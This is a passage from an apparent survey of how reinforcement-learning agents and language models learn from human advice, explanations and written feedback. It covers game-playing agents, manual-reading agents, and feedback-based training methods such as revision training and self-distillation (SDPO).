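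A neural network first learns to translate sentences into situations and actions. Its input might be "I am dodging the obstacle that is coming up beside me." Its target is the 3-by-3 grid of squares around the player when the sentence was written, together with the action taken. When the agent later enters a new situation, the system searches the stored sentences for the one that best fits the agent's surroundings and one of the available actions. The network then calculates l_a, the log probability of each action a given that sentence, and turns these into advice:

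Pr_c(a) = exp(l_a/τ) / Σ exp(l_a′/τ).

The number τ controls how much the advice counts. The researchers start it low, so the agent mostly follows the advice, and raise it during training. If τ is 1 in the example above, raising it to 5 flattens the advice from (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) to about (0.28, 0.43, 0.28). The combined probabilities become (0.43, 0.39, 0.17), and going up is again the most likely choice.

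Harrison and colleagues generated the training sentences instead of having people write them. They described the behaviour of 1,000 trained agents using a grammar they had built from things people had said. To imitate careless teachers, they made the grammar choose its rule at random for 20% of the sentences in one training set and 40% in another. In a shorter paper of the same title, Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2018) say that the sentences gave both the action and the reason for it.

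All the tests used three maps that differed from the training map. In the reported learning curves, agents with language-based advice learned faster on all three maps than agents without advice or agents that received the same example actions without the sentences. When actions sometimes failed at random, only the agents with language-based advice had settled on a good policy for the medium-difficulty map after 25,000 games.

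When actions never failed, the agents whose teachers made more errors did better on two of the three maps. Harrison and colleagues suggest that the errors kept the network from overfitting. This resembles Shah and colleagues' suggestion about random words, and it raises the same question about how much the meaning of the sentences mattered. The researchers didn't test completely random sentences as a control, or a network that learned to predict actions directly from the 3-by-3 grid. Such a network could also have generalised to similar situations, so some of the gain may have come simply from using a network.

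### Comments as evidence about rewards

Advice about actions can become useless when the situation changes, but a person's preferences may stay the same. Sumers and colleagues used the chat messages from their collecting game to estimate how much each kind of object was worth to the teacher. (Other researchers have read advice as evidence about a game's rules.)

The method gives each message a sentiment score, ζ, and a list of the features it refers to, f. It assumes that

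ζ = f · w + noise,

where w contains the unknown value of each feature. The learner starts with a bell-shaped prior over w and updates it after every message.

The features a message refers to depend on its type. "Keep it up excellent", with a score of 17, refers to what the robot has just collected. If it collected a pink square and a blue square, their values should add up to about 17, but the message doesn't show how to divide that total between them. "Top left would have been better" refers to the objects in that corner. "I think Yellow is bad", with a score of −16, refers to a single feature, so the learner can assign the whole score to yellow. A description therefore reveals more than praise does about what the teacher values. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise and criticism as the learner improved.

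Sumers and colleagues tested three artificial learners with human teachers. The first used the formula unchanged, and the second added assumptions about how people normally communicate. The third was a neural network trained on conversations between people to predict the rewards directly. All three learned from the teachers' messages, and the second did nearly as well as human learners, even though the humans could also see their scores.

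This is good evidence that the content of the messages mattered. The artificial learners saw no scores, so they could learn the objects' values only from the teachers' messages. Each level also had a different set of objects, so the learners had to apply their inferences to new layouts. But the game had just three colours and three shapes, and the first two learners relied on word lists specific to it. A household robot would have to work out for itself which features of a kitchen a complaint was about.

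### When a description beats an order

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked when a person should describe what matters instead of telling an agent what to do. In their example, a guide advising tourists who are picking mushrooms can tell them to take the spotted red mushroom (an instruction) or that spotted mushrooms are worth one point (a description).

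The answer depends on how many choices the tourist will make after hearing the message. If that number is H, the message's average benefit per choice is

U = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future,

where U_present is the expected reward from the mushrooms now in view and U_future is the average expected reward from those the tourist may see later. Suppose an instruction is worth 2 points now and 0.2 later, and a description is worth 1.5 now and 1 later. For a single choice, the instruction wins by 2 to 1.5. For two choices, the description wins by 1.25 to 1.1, and for four it wins by about 1.13 to 0.65.

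People seem to know this. In one experiment, 99 online participants each advised 28 tourists. Most chose instructions when the tourist would visit one patch of mushrooms and descriptions when the tourist would visit two or four. The participants picked their messages from drop-down menus and never saw the results.

Descriptions do better partly because the simulated tourist takes instructions literally and picks at random if the recommended mushroom isn't available. Sumers and colleagues also simulated a tourist who considers why a helpful guide would have chosen that message, and who might guess from an instruction that red or spotted mushrooms are valuable. With the messages people had chosen, the average future reward was 0.79 for the literal tourist and 0.94 for a tourist who reasoned this way and also had to infer how far ahead the guide was thinking. Most of the improvement came from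 instructions. An agent can therefore infer some of the reasons behind an order if it has a good model of the person giving it, but it has less need to do so when it is given a description.

The messages also helped agents that went on to learn from their own rewards. After 25 choices, an agent without advice fell 12.1 points short of perfect play. An agent that took the messages literally fell 10.2 points short, and the best agent that reasoned about the guide fell 9.4 points short.

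For an overseer, H is how long an agent will act without further supervision. An overseer can give orders when approving every step, but needs to explain what matters when leaving the agent alone for a week.

### Repairing a Mario bot

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) lets people correct an agent by editing its explanation. The agent is a bot that plays a clone of Super Mario Bros. When it makes a mistake, the user pauses the game and asks why. The bot fills in a template with its action, its current goal and the features of the situation that it treats as most relevant. In one example, the bot was about to run into an enemy, but it explained that running right was safe, given the enemy's position and the empty space ahead, and that its goal was to make progress. The user can use drop-down menus to change the action to "jump right", the goal to "kill an enemy" and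 the features to the ones that should matter.

The bot then practises in a small environment that matches those features and rewards only the new goal. It begins each attempt with the suggested action, then follows its old policy with a 20% chance of taking a random action. That chance rises by five percentage points after every failure. After three successes, the system calculates a new policy and applies it wherever the chosen features have the same values. This takes 5 to 30 seconds.

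The features chosen as the reason for a correction determine where it applies. Choosing the enemy's position applies the correction to every situation with an enemy in that position, including ones where it may be wrong. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that corrections with conflicting goals can cause unwanted behaviour in similar situations.

In the user study, 13 students and staff members with no expertise in reinforcement learning had to fix three bugs that stopped the bot from finishing a level. Twelve of them got the bot to the end of the level, and the repairs took about 25 minutes on average. Only eight could make every change they wanted. Most had a background in computer science, so the results may not hold for the general public.

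For comparison, the researchers trained eight new bots with different reward functions, which took three to seven hours per bot. Six fixed two of the bugs, two fixed none, and no bot fixed the bug described above. This shows that local corrections can work where adjusting the rewards fails, but not that users needed to state reasons. The researchers could have tested that by having another group choose only an action and a goal. They also didn't test the repaired bots on other levels, where a well-chosen reason should be most useful.

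### When an explanation is one more example

Tulli, Wallkötter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations*, expected explanations and demonstrations to speed up learning, especially in combination. They tested this with a two-player arithmetic game between two programs, a teacher and a learner. The teacher explained its moves by comparing them with up to three alternatives. The learner received these explanations only as numbers, but one could be written as "I am making this move because that one would earn three points less".

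Tulli and colleagues trained 100 agents in each of four conditions: experience alone, experience with explanations, experience with demonstrations, and all three. Agents with explanations needed slightly fewer examples to win most of their games, but adding demonstrations didn't help further. They concluded that the data didn't support their hypothesis, and suspect that other settings of the learning algorithm mattered more. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the explanations had little to do with the structure of the task, which fits the details of the experiment. If the teacher's move earned 5 points and an alternative would have earned 3 less, the learner recorded that the alternative earns 2, which it would also have learned by trying that move.

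Every agent in the experiment also received the same total number of examples, with each explanation counted as one, so explanations replaced other examples instead of adding to them. The game was easy enough that the learners started beating their teacher within about 250 examples, which left little room for improvement. The result is a reason to doubt that explanations help when a system reduces them to rewards for single moves, but it provides little evidence about sentences written by people.

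### What untrained teachers can contribute

Only one of these studies comes close to having an ordinary person explain a task in their own words to an agent that then learns it. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021) is a second example, though its crowd workers described policies without necessarily giving reasons. Each worker filled in a decision tree for driving a taxi or a car on a highway, then described it in free text. A neural network learned to turn the 400 descriptions back into trees, which served as starting policies for reinforcement learning. The network reproduced the exact tree for 86% of taxi descriptions and 80% of highway ones. Those figures may be too high, because the researchers added paraphrases before splitting the data, so a test description could be a reworded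 training one.

Starting from people's descriptions instead of random trees raised the best reward from 8.3 to 8.8 in the taxi task and from 9.8 to 10.0 in the highway task. But the figures for people's descriptions are averages over the best five of 10 to 15 trees, so they don't show what a typical worker's description would achieve.

| Study | Teachers | Wording | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
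| Kuhlmann and colleagues, soccer | The researchers | Formal rules | No advice |
| Krening and colleagues, Mario | 5 people | Choices from a list | No advice, harmful advice |
| Harrison and colleagues, Frogger | A program | Generated sentences | No advice, actions without sentences |
| Sumers and colleagues, collecting game | Crowd workers | Free chat | Human learners |
| Sumers and colleagues, mushrooms | 99 people | Drop-down menus | No advice, literal reading |
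| Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, Mario | 13 people | Templates | Bots with other reward functions |
| Tulli and colleagues, arithmetic game | A program | Numbers | Experience alone, demonstrations |
| Tambwekar and colleagues, driving | Crowd workers | Free text, after filling in a tree | Random starting policies |

The studies suggest that people without machine learning training can teach an agent something useful, particularly when a form or menu reminds them what to cover. Without a reminder, they may forget the most important danger, as Krening and colleagues' participants forgot the chasms. Free chat can also work, as it did in the collecting game, at least when there are few features to talk about and the teacher can comment again after seeing what the learner does. The two Mario studies had only five and 13 teachers, too few to tell how often an untrained person's advice would make an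 agent worse.

Most of the comparisons are with agents that received less information about the task, so they show that advice is better than no advice but don't isolate the value of giving a reason. None of these studies included a direct test, which would tell one group of agents to "jump on enemies" and another to "jump on enemies so you do not lose a life", then put both in a level where jumping on a new kind of enemy is fatal.

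## Advice read as evidence about a game's rules

Krening and colleagues' Mario agent could not use the second half of "Jump on an enemy so you do not lose a life." In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) built an agent that can use such a reason, because it treats what people say as evidence about a game's rules. In one of their games, a person who had finished playing told the next player, "Avoid touching the moving yellow square because they can kill you." Given this advice, the agent becomes more confident that yellow squares kill and plans its moves accordingly. Kuhlmann and colleagues' soccer players would have needed a rule about which move to make near a yellow square.

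### Candidate rules as programs

The games consist of coloured squares on a grid, and players must find out what the colours mean. Colas and colleagues wrote ten games in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which defines a game by a short list of rules. The rules give each colour a type, such as an immovable block, a missile or a chaser. They also specify what happens when two colours collide, what earns points, and how the player wins or loses.

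The agent uses the same language for its guesses. Each guess is a complete set of rules, T, that the agent can run as a game. After some experience of playing, E, and a message of advice, L, the probability of a rule set is

P(T|E,L) ∝ P(E|T) P(L|T) P(T).

P(T) is the prior, which favours simple games. For example, it gives any two colours only a 25% chance of affecting each other. P(E|T) measures how well the rules predict what the agent has seen, and P(L|T) measures how well they predict the advice. In Hase and Bansal's scheme, this advice would count as a prior, because it changes which rules the agent believes.

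The agent calculates P(E|T) by simulation. It divides its experience into small events, such as a square moving or disappearing, and treats them as independent given the rules. For each event, it sets the candidate game to the state just before the event, repeats its own action and runs the step 20 times. If the event happens in 15 of the 20 runs, its probability is 0.75. The agent then multiplies the probabilities of all the events to get P(E|T).

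A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, supplies P(L|T). The agent prompts Llama with the candidate rules and a request for advice to a future player, then measures the probability that Llama would write exactly the message L. This probability is tiny for any message longer than a few words, but only the ratio between candidates matters. "Avoid yellow at all cost!" is much more probable as advice about a game where yellow kills than about one where yellow is harmless.

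Strictly speaking, advice is evidence about what the adviser believes, and those beliefs depend on what the adviser experienced during play. Colas and colleagues say in slides about the work that inferring both the beliefs and the experiences behind them would be hard, so they assume that the adviser knows the true rules.

### Searching and planning

A game with five colours has more than 10²⁰ possible rule sets, so the agent keeps only 20 candidates at a time. It regularly copies the more probable ones and drops the others. It also tries changing a single rule in a candidate, which turns T into T′, and accepts the change with probability

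min(1, P(T′|E,L) / P(T|E,L)).

An improvement therefore always survives, and a change that makes the candidate a third as probable survives a third of the time.

The advice also influences which changes the agent tries. Llama answers multiple-choice questions about the message, such as what happens to the player on touching yellow, and the agent gives these answers half the weight when choosing a new rule. The standard version of this algorithm corrects for this bias when deciding whether to accept a change. The published formula omits the correction, so the advice in effect counts twice, and the agent may give it more weight than Bayes' rule would justify.

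To choose its moves, the agent takes the most probable rule set and lists the collisions it could cause. A collision that helps to win the game is worth 10 points, one that creates a useful tool is worth 6, and one that only earns a reward is worth 2. The agent adds up to 1 point for curiosity, equal to the share of the 20 candidate rule sets whose prediction about the collision differs from the most common one. It then picks a collision at random as its goal, favouring those with more points, and simulates sequences of ten moves to reach it. A sequence gains up to 1 point for progress towards the goal, 100 for winning and any points scored in the game, and it loses 100 for losing.

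### A warning and a test

Suppose the agent starts with a 10% belief that yellow kills, and then reads "avoid yellow". Suppose also that a player would write this with probability 0.2 if yellow kills and 0.01 if it doesn't. The new belief is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.02 / 0.029 ≈ 0.69.

Now the agent touches a yellow square and survives. Let the probability of surviving be 0.05 if yellow kills, to allow for some error in the simulations, and 1 if it doesn't. The belief becomes

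(0.69 × 0.05) / (0.69 × 0.05 + 0.31 × 1) ≈ 0.10.

The advice made the odds 20 times higher and the touch made them 20 times lower, so one harmless touch cancels the warning completely.

But an agent that obeys the advice never touches yellow. If yellow kills in 14 of the 20 candidate rule sets, touching it earns only 0.3 points for curiosity. The most probable rule set will usually be one of those 14, and under its rules any plan that ends on a yellow square scores about −99, while standing still scores 0. Because the agent stays away, it sees nothing that contradicts the warning and remains 69% sure that yellow kills.

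Staying away from yellow can be reasonable. The odds are about 2.2 to 1 that yellow kills, so testing it is worth risking a life only if learning that it is harmless would save more than 2.2 lives. The calculation is different for a group, because one player's test could spare everyone else a false warning.

The result also depends heavily on how often people give false warnings. If the probability of reading "avoid yellow" when yellow is harmless were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the advice would raise the agent's belief only to 0.31. Llama's probabilities implicitly set this rate. A person who caught an adviser in one mistake would probably start to doubt the rest of the message, but the agent has no estimate of the adviser's reliability to lower.

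### The experiment with people

Colas and colleagues divided 120 online participants into three groups of 40. One group learned only by playing, another also read advice from earlier human players, and the third also read advice written by the artificial agent. Each participant played five of the ten games, chosen at random, and each game had four levels. Afterwards, everyone wrote advice for a future player and could earn up to 20 cents more per game if their readers did well. The researchers also ran the agent 20 times in each condition with the same messages.

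The paper is inconsistent about how many lives players had. The methods section and the instructions to participants give 15, but a caption gives 10, and the results describe games as solved within 10 lives. Players probably had 15, because the instructions are the best evidence of what they were told. The analysis may cover only the first 10.

With advice from people, human players needed a median of 2.25 attempts instead of 4, and the agent needed 1.25 instead of 2.5. Colas and colleagues also calculated a score from 0 to 1 that rises when players complete more levels and do so sooner. The gains below are relative to learning from experience alone.

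| Learner | Gain from people's advice | Gain from the agent's advice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Agent | 0.04 | 0.088 |

The agent gained only 0.04, even though its attempts halved. It had less room to improve than the participants because it could already solve all ten games without advice, while the median participant solved nine.

Most of the agent's benefit came from Llama's suggestions of rules to try. Without them, the agent scored 0.058 lower but still beat experience alone by 0.030. These figures add up to 0.088, so the test presumably used the agent's own advice. If so, about two-thirds of the gain came from finding good candidate rules faster, and the rest from using the advice to judge them.

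Learning the rules was the main difficulty in these games. An agent that had the true rules from the start solved most games in its first life. A standard deep reinforcement-learning agent didn't complete a single level in ten lives, and it still couldn't solve most games after 2,000 attempts at each. Llama 3.1 70B, playing directly and keeping notes, completed no levels in seven of the ten games. Advice hardly helped it, and even with advice it solved the first level in only three games.

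Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better. But Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, found that more recent language agents still have trouble learning from repeated play. People and agents played many rounds of three strategy games, including a small version of Othello, without receiving advice. People steadily gave up tempting but short-sighted moves, while the agents' improvements were erratic and often didn't last.

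### Which advice helped

Colas and colleagues found that 88% of the human messages described how the game worked, 74% described how to lose and 64% described how to win. Longer messages and those with detailed information about how to win helped more.

Messages that helped people also tended to help the agent, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.24, so how much a message helped one kind of learner is a poor predictor of how much it will help the other. Advice was most useful in games with hidden rules or many dangers. In *relational*, a game where players have to push objects together to create new ones, those who read about this found the important combinations 43% to 83% faster. In four games, players who read about a danger died 37% to 67% less often. Advice was least useful to people in games that mainly tested their reactions, such as shooting down aliens.

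Colas and colleagues didn't include a control with scrambled messages or messages from another game. Such a control seems less necessary here than in the classifier studies, because the agent's parameters don't change and an irrelevant message has no obvious way to improve its play. The effects were also specific: warnings about a danger reduced deaths, and descriptions of a tool led players to the tool. But people who mention the important danger may also write better messages in general, so the percentages could overstate the effect of a single sentence.

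### The harmless green blocks

About 11% of the human messages contained errors. In a game called *avoidGeorge*, one message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The instructions had told participants that messages might contain mistakes, but the person who read this one still didn't touch a green block in the first three attempts. Neither did the agent that received the same message. Other players touched green blocks five times on average over the same period.

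This case involves only one message and two readers, and it doesn't show how much the error hurt their play. Still, it is good evidence that a message's content matters, because the false statement changed behaviour in the direction it described. It also matches the worked example, in which a learner that believes a warning stops collecting the evidence that could refute it. Colas and colleagues connect this to research in developmental psychology, which found that children explore a toy less after a teacher has shown them how it works.

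An agent can mislead itself in the same way. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a language agent based on Claude Opus 5 played a game about combining gems. After one combination failed, the agent wrote "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating the same plan. This case was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes.

Advice that sounds harmless can still hurt learning. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the researchers told an agent to go up whenever it was on a ladder. This made learning much worse in a simple game without enemies, which the agent could master on its own.

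Bad advice does less damage when an agent has plenty of time to practise. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), researchers wrote good, mediocre and bad advice for agents in small grid worlds. On two simple tasks, the agents reached similar scores within a million steps whichever advice they started with. A player with 15 lives can't count on recovering like this, and also has the most to gain from good advice.

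One safeguard is to let the agent learn when to ignore advice. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025), a language model's hints are an extra input that the agent can ignore. The hints were often imperfect, but on the hardest task they raised the success rate from 17.2% to 29.5%. However, an agent needs many attempts to learn which hints to trust, and Colas and colleagues' agent gets a single message about each game.

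### People and agents as teachers

The agent writes advice by describing its most probable rule set to Llama and asking for a message. This advice helped people slightly more than advice from other people did, but the difference (0.035) could be due to chance. The agent clearly learned more from agent-written advice than from people's.

Two features of the design favour this result. Llama was prompted to mention every important interaction and always say how to win and lose, while human writers had no such instructions and often left out rules they had discovered. The agent also interprets messages by estimating how likely Llama would be to write them, which assumes that Llama is the writer. That assumption is exactly right for Llama's own messages.

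People's advice included remarks that the rule language can't express, such as "take time to look for safe patterns" and a comparison of an orange square to the Terminator. Human readers can use such remarks, but for the agent they are mostly noise. To separate the effect of people's wording from that of their knowledge, Colas and colleagues had the agent write messages based on recordings of people's games. Other agents learned more from these than from the people's own messages, which suggests that the wording was the problem. However, the reported difference of 0.21 is surprisingly large, at more than twice the gain from the agent's usual advice.

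The researchers also tested whether knowledge can build up along a chain of ten agents. Each agent had only two lives and then wrote advice for the next. In eight of the ten games, later agents scored 0.44 to 0.57 higher than the first. In the other two, the first agent already played well.

The assumption that advisers know the true rules is least accurate in these chains, because an agent with two lives passes on guesses as if they were facts. Experience evidently corrected enough errors for scores to rise, but progress sometimes reversed in two games. In *plaqueAttack*, players can survive by destroying attackers or by repairing damaged bases, and a message describing one strategy could keep later agents from trying the other. Colas and colleagues suggest combining advice from several teachers. This would also help with false warnings, since different people are unlikely to make the same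 mistake.

### Agents that read manuals

Learning a game from written guidance predates modern language models. In 2011, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay introduced an agent that played the strategy game Civilization II using its official manual, a text of 2,083 sentences for new players. The manual recommends building cities on plains or grassland beside a river, and explains that cities near water can irrigate their crops.

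The agent has to learn what the words mean while it plays. At each turn, it simulates 500 possible continuations of the game, each 20 steps long. A neural network picks the sentence that seems most relevant to the situation and the action under consideration, and labels its words as describing an action, a situation or neither. It then predicts the action's value, Q, from the labelled words and the state of the game. If the simulation ends with a score of R, training adjusts the whole network to reduce

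½(Q − R)².

When a sentence leads to better predictions, the agent becomes more likely to choose it again. In this way, the agent learned to associate grassland with the words "city" and "build".

*Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) compared this agent with several others. The table shows how often each agent beat the game's built-in opponent within 100 steps, across 200 games.

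| Agent | Wins (%) |
|---|---|
| Simple model, no manual | 17.3 |
| Neural network, no manual | 26.1 |
| Neural network, scrambled manual | 40.3 |
| Neural network, real manual | 53.7 |

The scrambled manual, which had the same words in random order, produced about half of the original manual's gain over the network without a manual. Random words had a similar effect in Shah and colleagues' study of a language model. Here the likely reason is that an agent with any manual, even a scrambled one, has a larger network. The rest of the gain depended on the text being in order.

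In full-length games, the agent won 65.4% of the time with the manual, while the best agent without it won 31.5%. This is the 34-point improvement reported in the paper's abstract, but the comparison didn't include a scrambled manual, so the effect of the content may be much smaller. The win rates published in 2011 were even higher because the game crashed more often when the agent was losing, a bug that Branavan and colleagues later found and fixed.

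The manual helped mainly at the start. An agent that stopped consulting it after 50 steps won just as often as one that used it throughout. This is what one would expect from a manual written for beginners, and it suggests that advice is most valuable before a player has much experience.

More recent agents can apply what they learn about language to new games. In *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, Nguyen and Lee (2025) trained an agent on games in which it must collect a message, deliver it and avoid an enemy. A short manual identifies the characters by how they move, as in "The ferry chasing you is an enemy". After ten million steps of training, the agent won 96.6% of new games in which the characters moved in familiar combinations, but only 51.6% of those with new combinations. An older agent that practised on easier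 games first had won 95% of games with new combinations, so the failure isn't inevitable. Still, the newer agent's results show that an agent can seem to understand a manual while relying partly on patterns from training. Colas and colleagues' agent needs no such training, since Llama can already interpret English and the rule language already defines chasing.

A language model that can read a manual may still play badly. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three small language models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on text descriptions of 23 Atari games. In one condition, the prompt included a summary of the game's manual, and in another it included a recording of expert play. Together, manuals and recordings more than doubled scores on average, but scores stayed below 10% of human level in over 90% of the tests. The benchmark allows games of up to 100,000 steps, but the researchers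 stopped after 1,000 to save money. They also didn't test a scrambled manual, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the manual's content.

These results resemble Llama's failure to use advice when it played Colas and colleagues' games directly. The same model was useful when it only had to connect sentences with rules while a separate program did the planning.

### What the rule language contributes

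Colas and colleagues wrote the games in the same language that the agent uses for its guesses, which gives it a large advantage because the true rules are always among the possibilities. The agent is built to assume that the world consists of a few kinds of object, that all squares of one colour behave alike, and that anything important happens when two colours meet. A rule about yellow therefore applies on every later level without further learning. The researchers also chose by hand how much each type of goal is worth, and told Llama how to translate common phrases, such as "collect", into rules.

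The rule language also lets the agent learn rules that the advice omits. If a message doesn't mention that orange kills, the agent can still consider that rule because it is one of the standard interactions, and a single death will make it much more probable.

Language models can now write a game's rules in Python, which is far more flexible than VGDL. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a model a game's written rules and some records of random play. The model wrote a program to simulate the game and corrected it until it reproduced the records or the budget ran out. A search algorithm then used the program to choose moves. Across ten board and card games, four of them new, this method did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine. However, the written rules described the game itself rather than one player's recollections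 of it.

This approach may lose the protection against gaps. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) left one rule out of the description of a board game, a tiebreak that decides about half of the games between competent players. Versions of GPT-5 wrote programs that passed every test on random play but lacked the tiebreak. Against an opponent with the true rules, an agent that also lacked the tiebreak scored 40.4%, while an agent with the true rules scored 49.5%.

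Random play seldom reaches the tiebreak, so the tests can miss it. If a rule comes up in a fraction r of random games, the chance that N games never show it is (1 − r)^N. The expected harm is therefore

danger = (cost of lacking the rule) × (1 − r)^N.

The tiebreak decided 2.5% of random games, and omitting it lowered the win rate by 0.091, so the expected loss in win rate is about 0.055 with 20 test games and 0.007 with 100. But this formula covers only failures to notice the gap. Even when Aguilar Martín gave the models examples in which the tiebreak applied, they coded only the rules they had read and didn't infer the missing one, so completing the description worked better than adding examples.

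That would be a serious weakness with human advice, which is usually incomplete. One possible remedy is to record uncertainty explicitly alongside the code. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, using notes in English, probabilities for what each type of object does, and a Python simulation. However, the agent learns from its own play rather than from a teacher.

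Colas and colleagues therefore haven't shown whether advice would work as well when the agent's guesses may not include the true rules. This could happen in a kitchen, where objects of the same colour behave differently and many events don't involve collisions. They name Python programs, continuous environments and advice about strategy as directions for future work. A useful first experiment would be to give a system like Lehrach and colleagues' the messages that people wrote for the ten games, including the one about the green blocks.

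## Written feedback in the training of language models

Colas and colleagues' agent used each piece of advice in one game, and the advice didn't change the language model that interpreted it. Developers usually want a comment on one answer to improve later answers that nobody comments on. Researchers mostly call these comments feedback rather than explanations, and in many of them people describe how to improve an answer as well as what is wrong with it.

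### Training on revised answers

An early method uses a comment to get a better answer, then trains the model on that answer. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, applied it to summaries of Reddit posts:

1. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, summarises a post.
2. A person writes a comment on the summary.
3. InstructGPT reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes 20 revisions.
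4. A program picks the revision whose meaning is closest to the comment.
5. GPT-3 trains to write that revision when given only the post.

The comment doesn't appear in the final training data, so the method in effect turns feedback into a demonstration.

The researchers wrote 100 comments themselves. On 100 new posts, evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on revisions to the posters' own summaries 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. When evaluators compared the two models directly, they preferred the one trained on revisions 57% of the time, with a standard error of five points, so its advantage could be due to chance.

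There is better evidence that the comments affected the revisions. The selected revisions included at least one point from the comment 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions written without it. The ability to use comments depended on the size of the model. When the researchers asked models to delete particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right result 38.5% of the time, while the smaller ones did so less than 9% of the time.

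A year later, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger study, in which hired annotators commented on 5,000 summaries, describing the most important shortcoming of each. With only 100 of these comments, training on revisions was no better than training on unrevised summaries (both scored 19.6%). The annotators' comments were also more varied than the researchers' own had been, and picking the revision closest in meaning to the comment no longer worked better than picking one at random. The researchers instead asked a language model which revision best incorporated the comment. Its choices beat random ones 56% of the time, but choosing the longest revision beat random choice 65% of the time. Evaluators evidently liked longer summaries, which may have favored revisions that add missing information.

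Results improved steadily with more comments, and training on revisions worked at least as well as training on summaries that the annotators had written. For each post, the best system generated 64 summaries and selected one using a model trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. Evaluators preferred its summaries to the annotators' 50.8% of the time. This was a harder comparison than in the first study, because the annotators wrote much better summaries than Reddit users did. But the selection step also contributed to the result, so the 50.8% doesn't measure the effect of the comments alone.

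The same method helped with programming. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* reports that human-written feedback raised a model's first-try success rate on basic Python problems by ten percentage points, or 38% in relative terms. Training on programs that people had repaired produced a smaller gain, which is surprising because a repaired program contains the whole solution. One possible reason is that a model learns more easily from its own revisions, which resemble the code it already writes.

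### Self-distillation

Training on a revision treats every word of it as equally worth copying, including the many words that were fine in the first attempt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback to work out which words in the original attempt to change. Their method, SDPO, has four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It receives feedback on the answer.
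3. The same model processes its answer again with the feedback in its prompt. It doesn't write anything new, but calculates how probable each token would have been if it had known the feedback.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

If x is the question, f the feedback and y_<t the part of the answer before position t, training minimises

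L(θ) = Σ_t KL(π_θ(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(·|x, f, y_<t)),

where KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) measures how far the probabilities p are from q. The second set of probabilities stays fixed during each update. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

In one of the paper's examples, the request is for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes "list(range(1, n + 1))", and the feedback is "Don't include n." Python's range stops just before its second number, so the fix is to remove "+ 1". Suppose the model has just two options after writing "n", with these invented probabilities:

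| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "+ 1" | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.50 |
| Closing bracket | 0.1 | 0.8 | +2.08 |

This position adds 0.9 × 1.50 − 0.1 × 2.08 ≈ 1.15 to the loss, and training makes "+ 1" less likely and the bracket more likely. At the word "return", the feedback changes nothing, so the loss is about zero and training leaves the word unchanged.

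Training on a scalar reward can't distinguish the mistakes in a failed attempt from the rest of it. In GRPO, a standard method, the model makes several attempts at a question, and every token in an attempt gets the same weight, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts are correct, every token in a failed attempt gets a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

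The example also shows the risk of training on incorrect feedback. "All numbers from 1 to n" would normally include n, so the feedback contradicts the request. SDPO would still train the model to leave out n in response to that request, because its loss depends on the content of the feedback, whether or not it is correct.

### What the feedback contributed

Hübotter and colleagues' main test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A program generated the feedback, such as "division by zero" with a line number and the input that caused the error. The model, Qwen3-8B, solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. However, the researchers seem to have trained and tested on the same problems, using a random half of the unit tests for feedback and the full set for the final score,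 so the result shows faster learning on those problems but not transfer to new ones.

On new questions in science and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, with SDPO ahead in seven of ten comparisons. The feedback in these tests was a correct solution that the model had found in another attempt at the same question, which is a demonstration rather than an explanation.

Such solutions also mattered in the programming test. After 60 steps of training, the model scored 39.9% with only the program's output as feedback, 42.6% with only its own correct solutions, and 48.3% with both. The program's output alone was thus no better than GRPO's final 41.2%, and most of SDPO's advantage appeared only when the model also had a correct solution.

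Another test separated the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of adjusting each token individually. The researchers averaged SDPO's adjustments over the whole answer, so that every token got the same weight, as in GRPO. This version still did significantly better than GRPO, which suggests that the feedback helped even when it couldn't single out the mistake. Adjusting tokens individually improved the results further. Training on correct answers that the model wrote after reading feedback, which is close to Scheurer and colleagues' method, gave 42.7%.

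SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback, which was also one of Hase and Bansal's six conditions. SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 models and worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Learning from a second attempt

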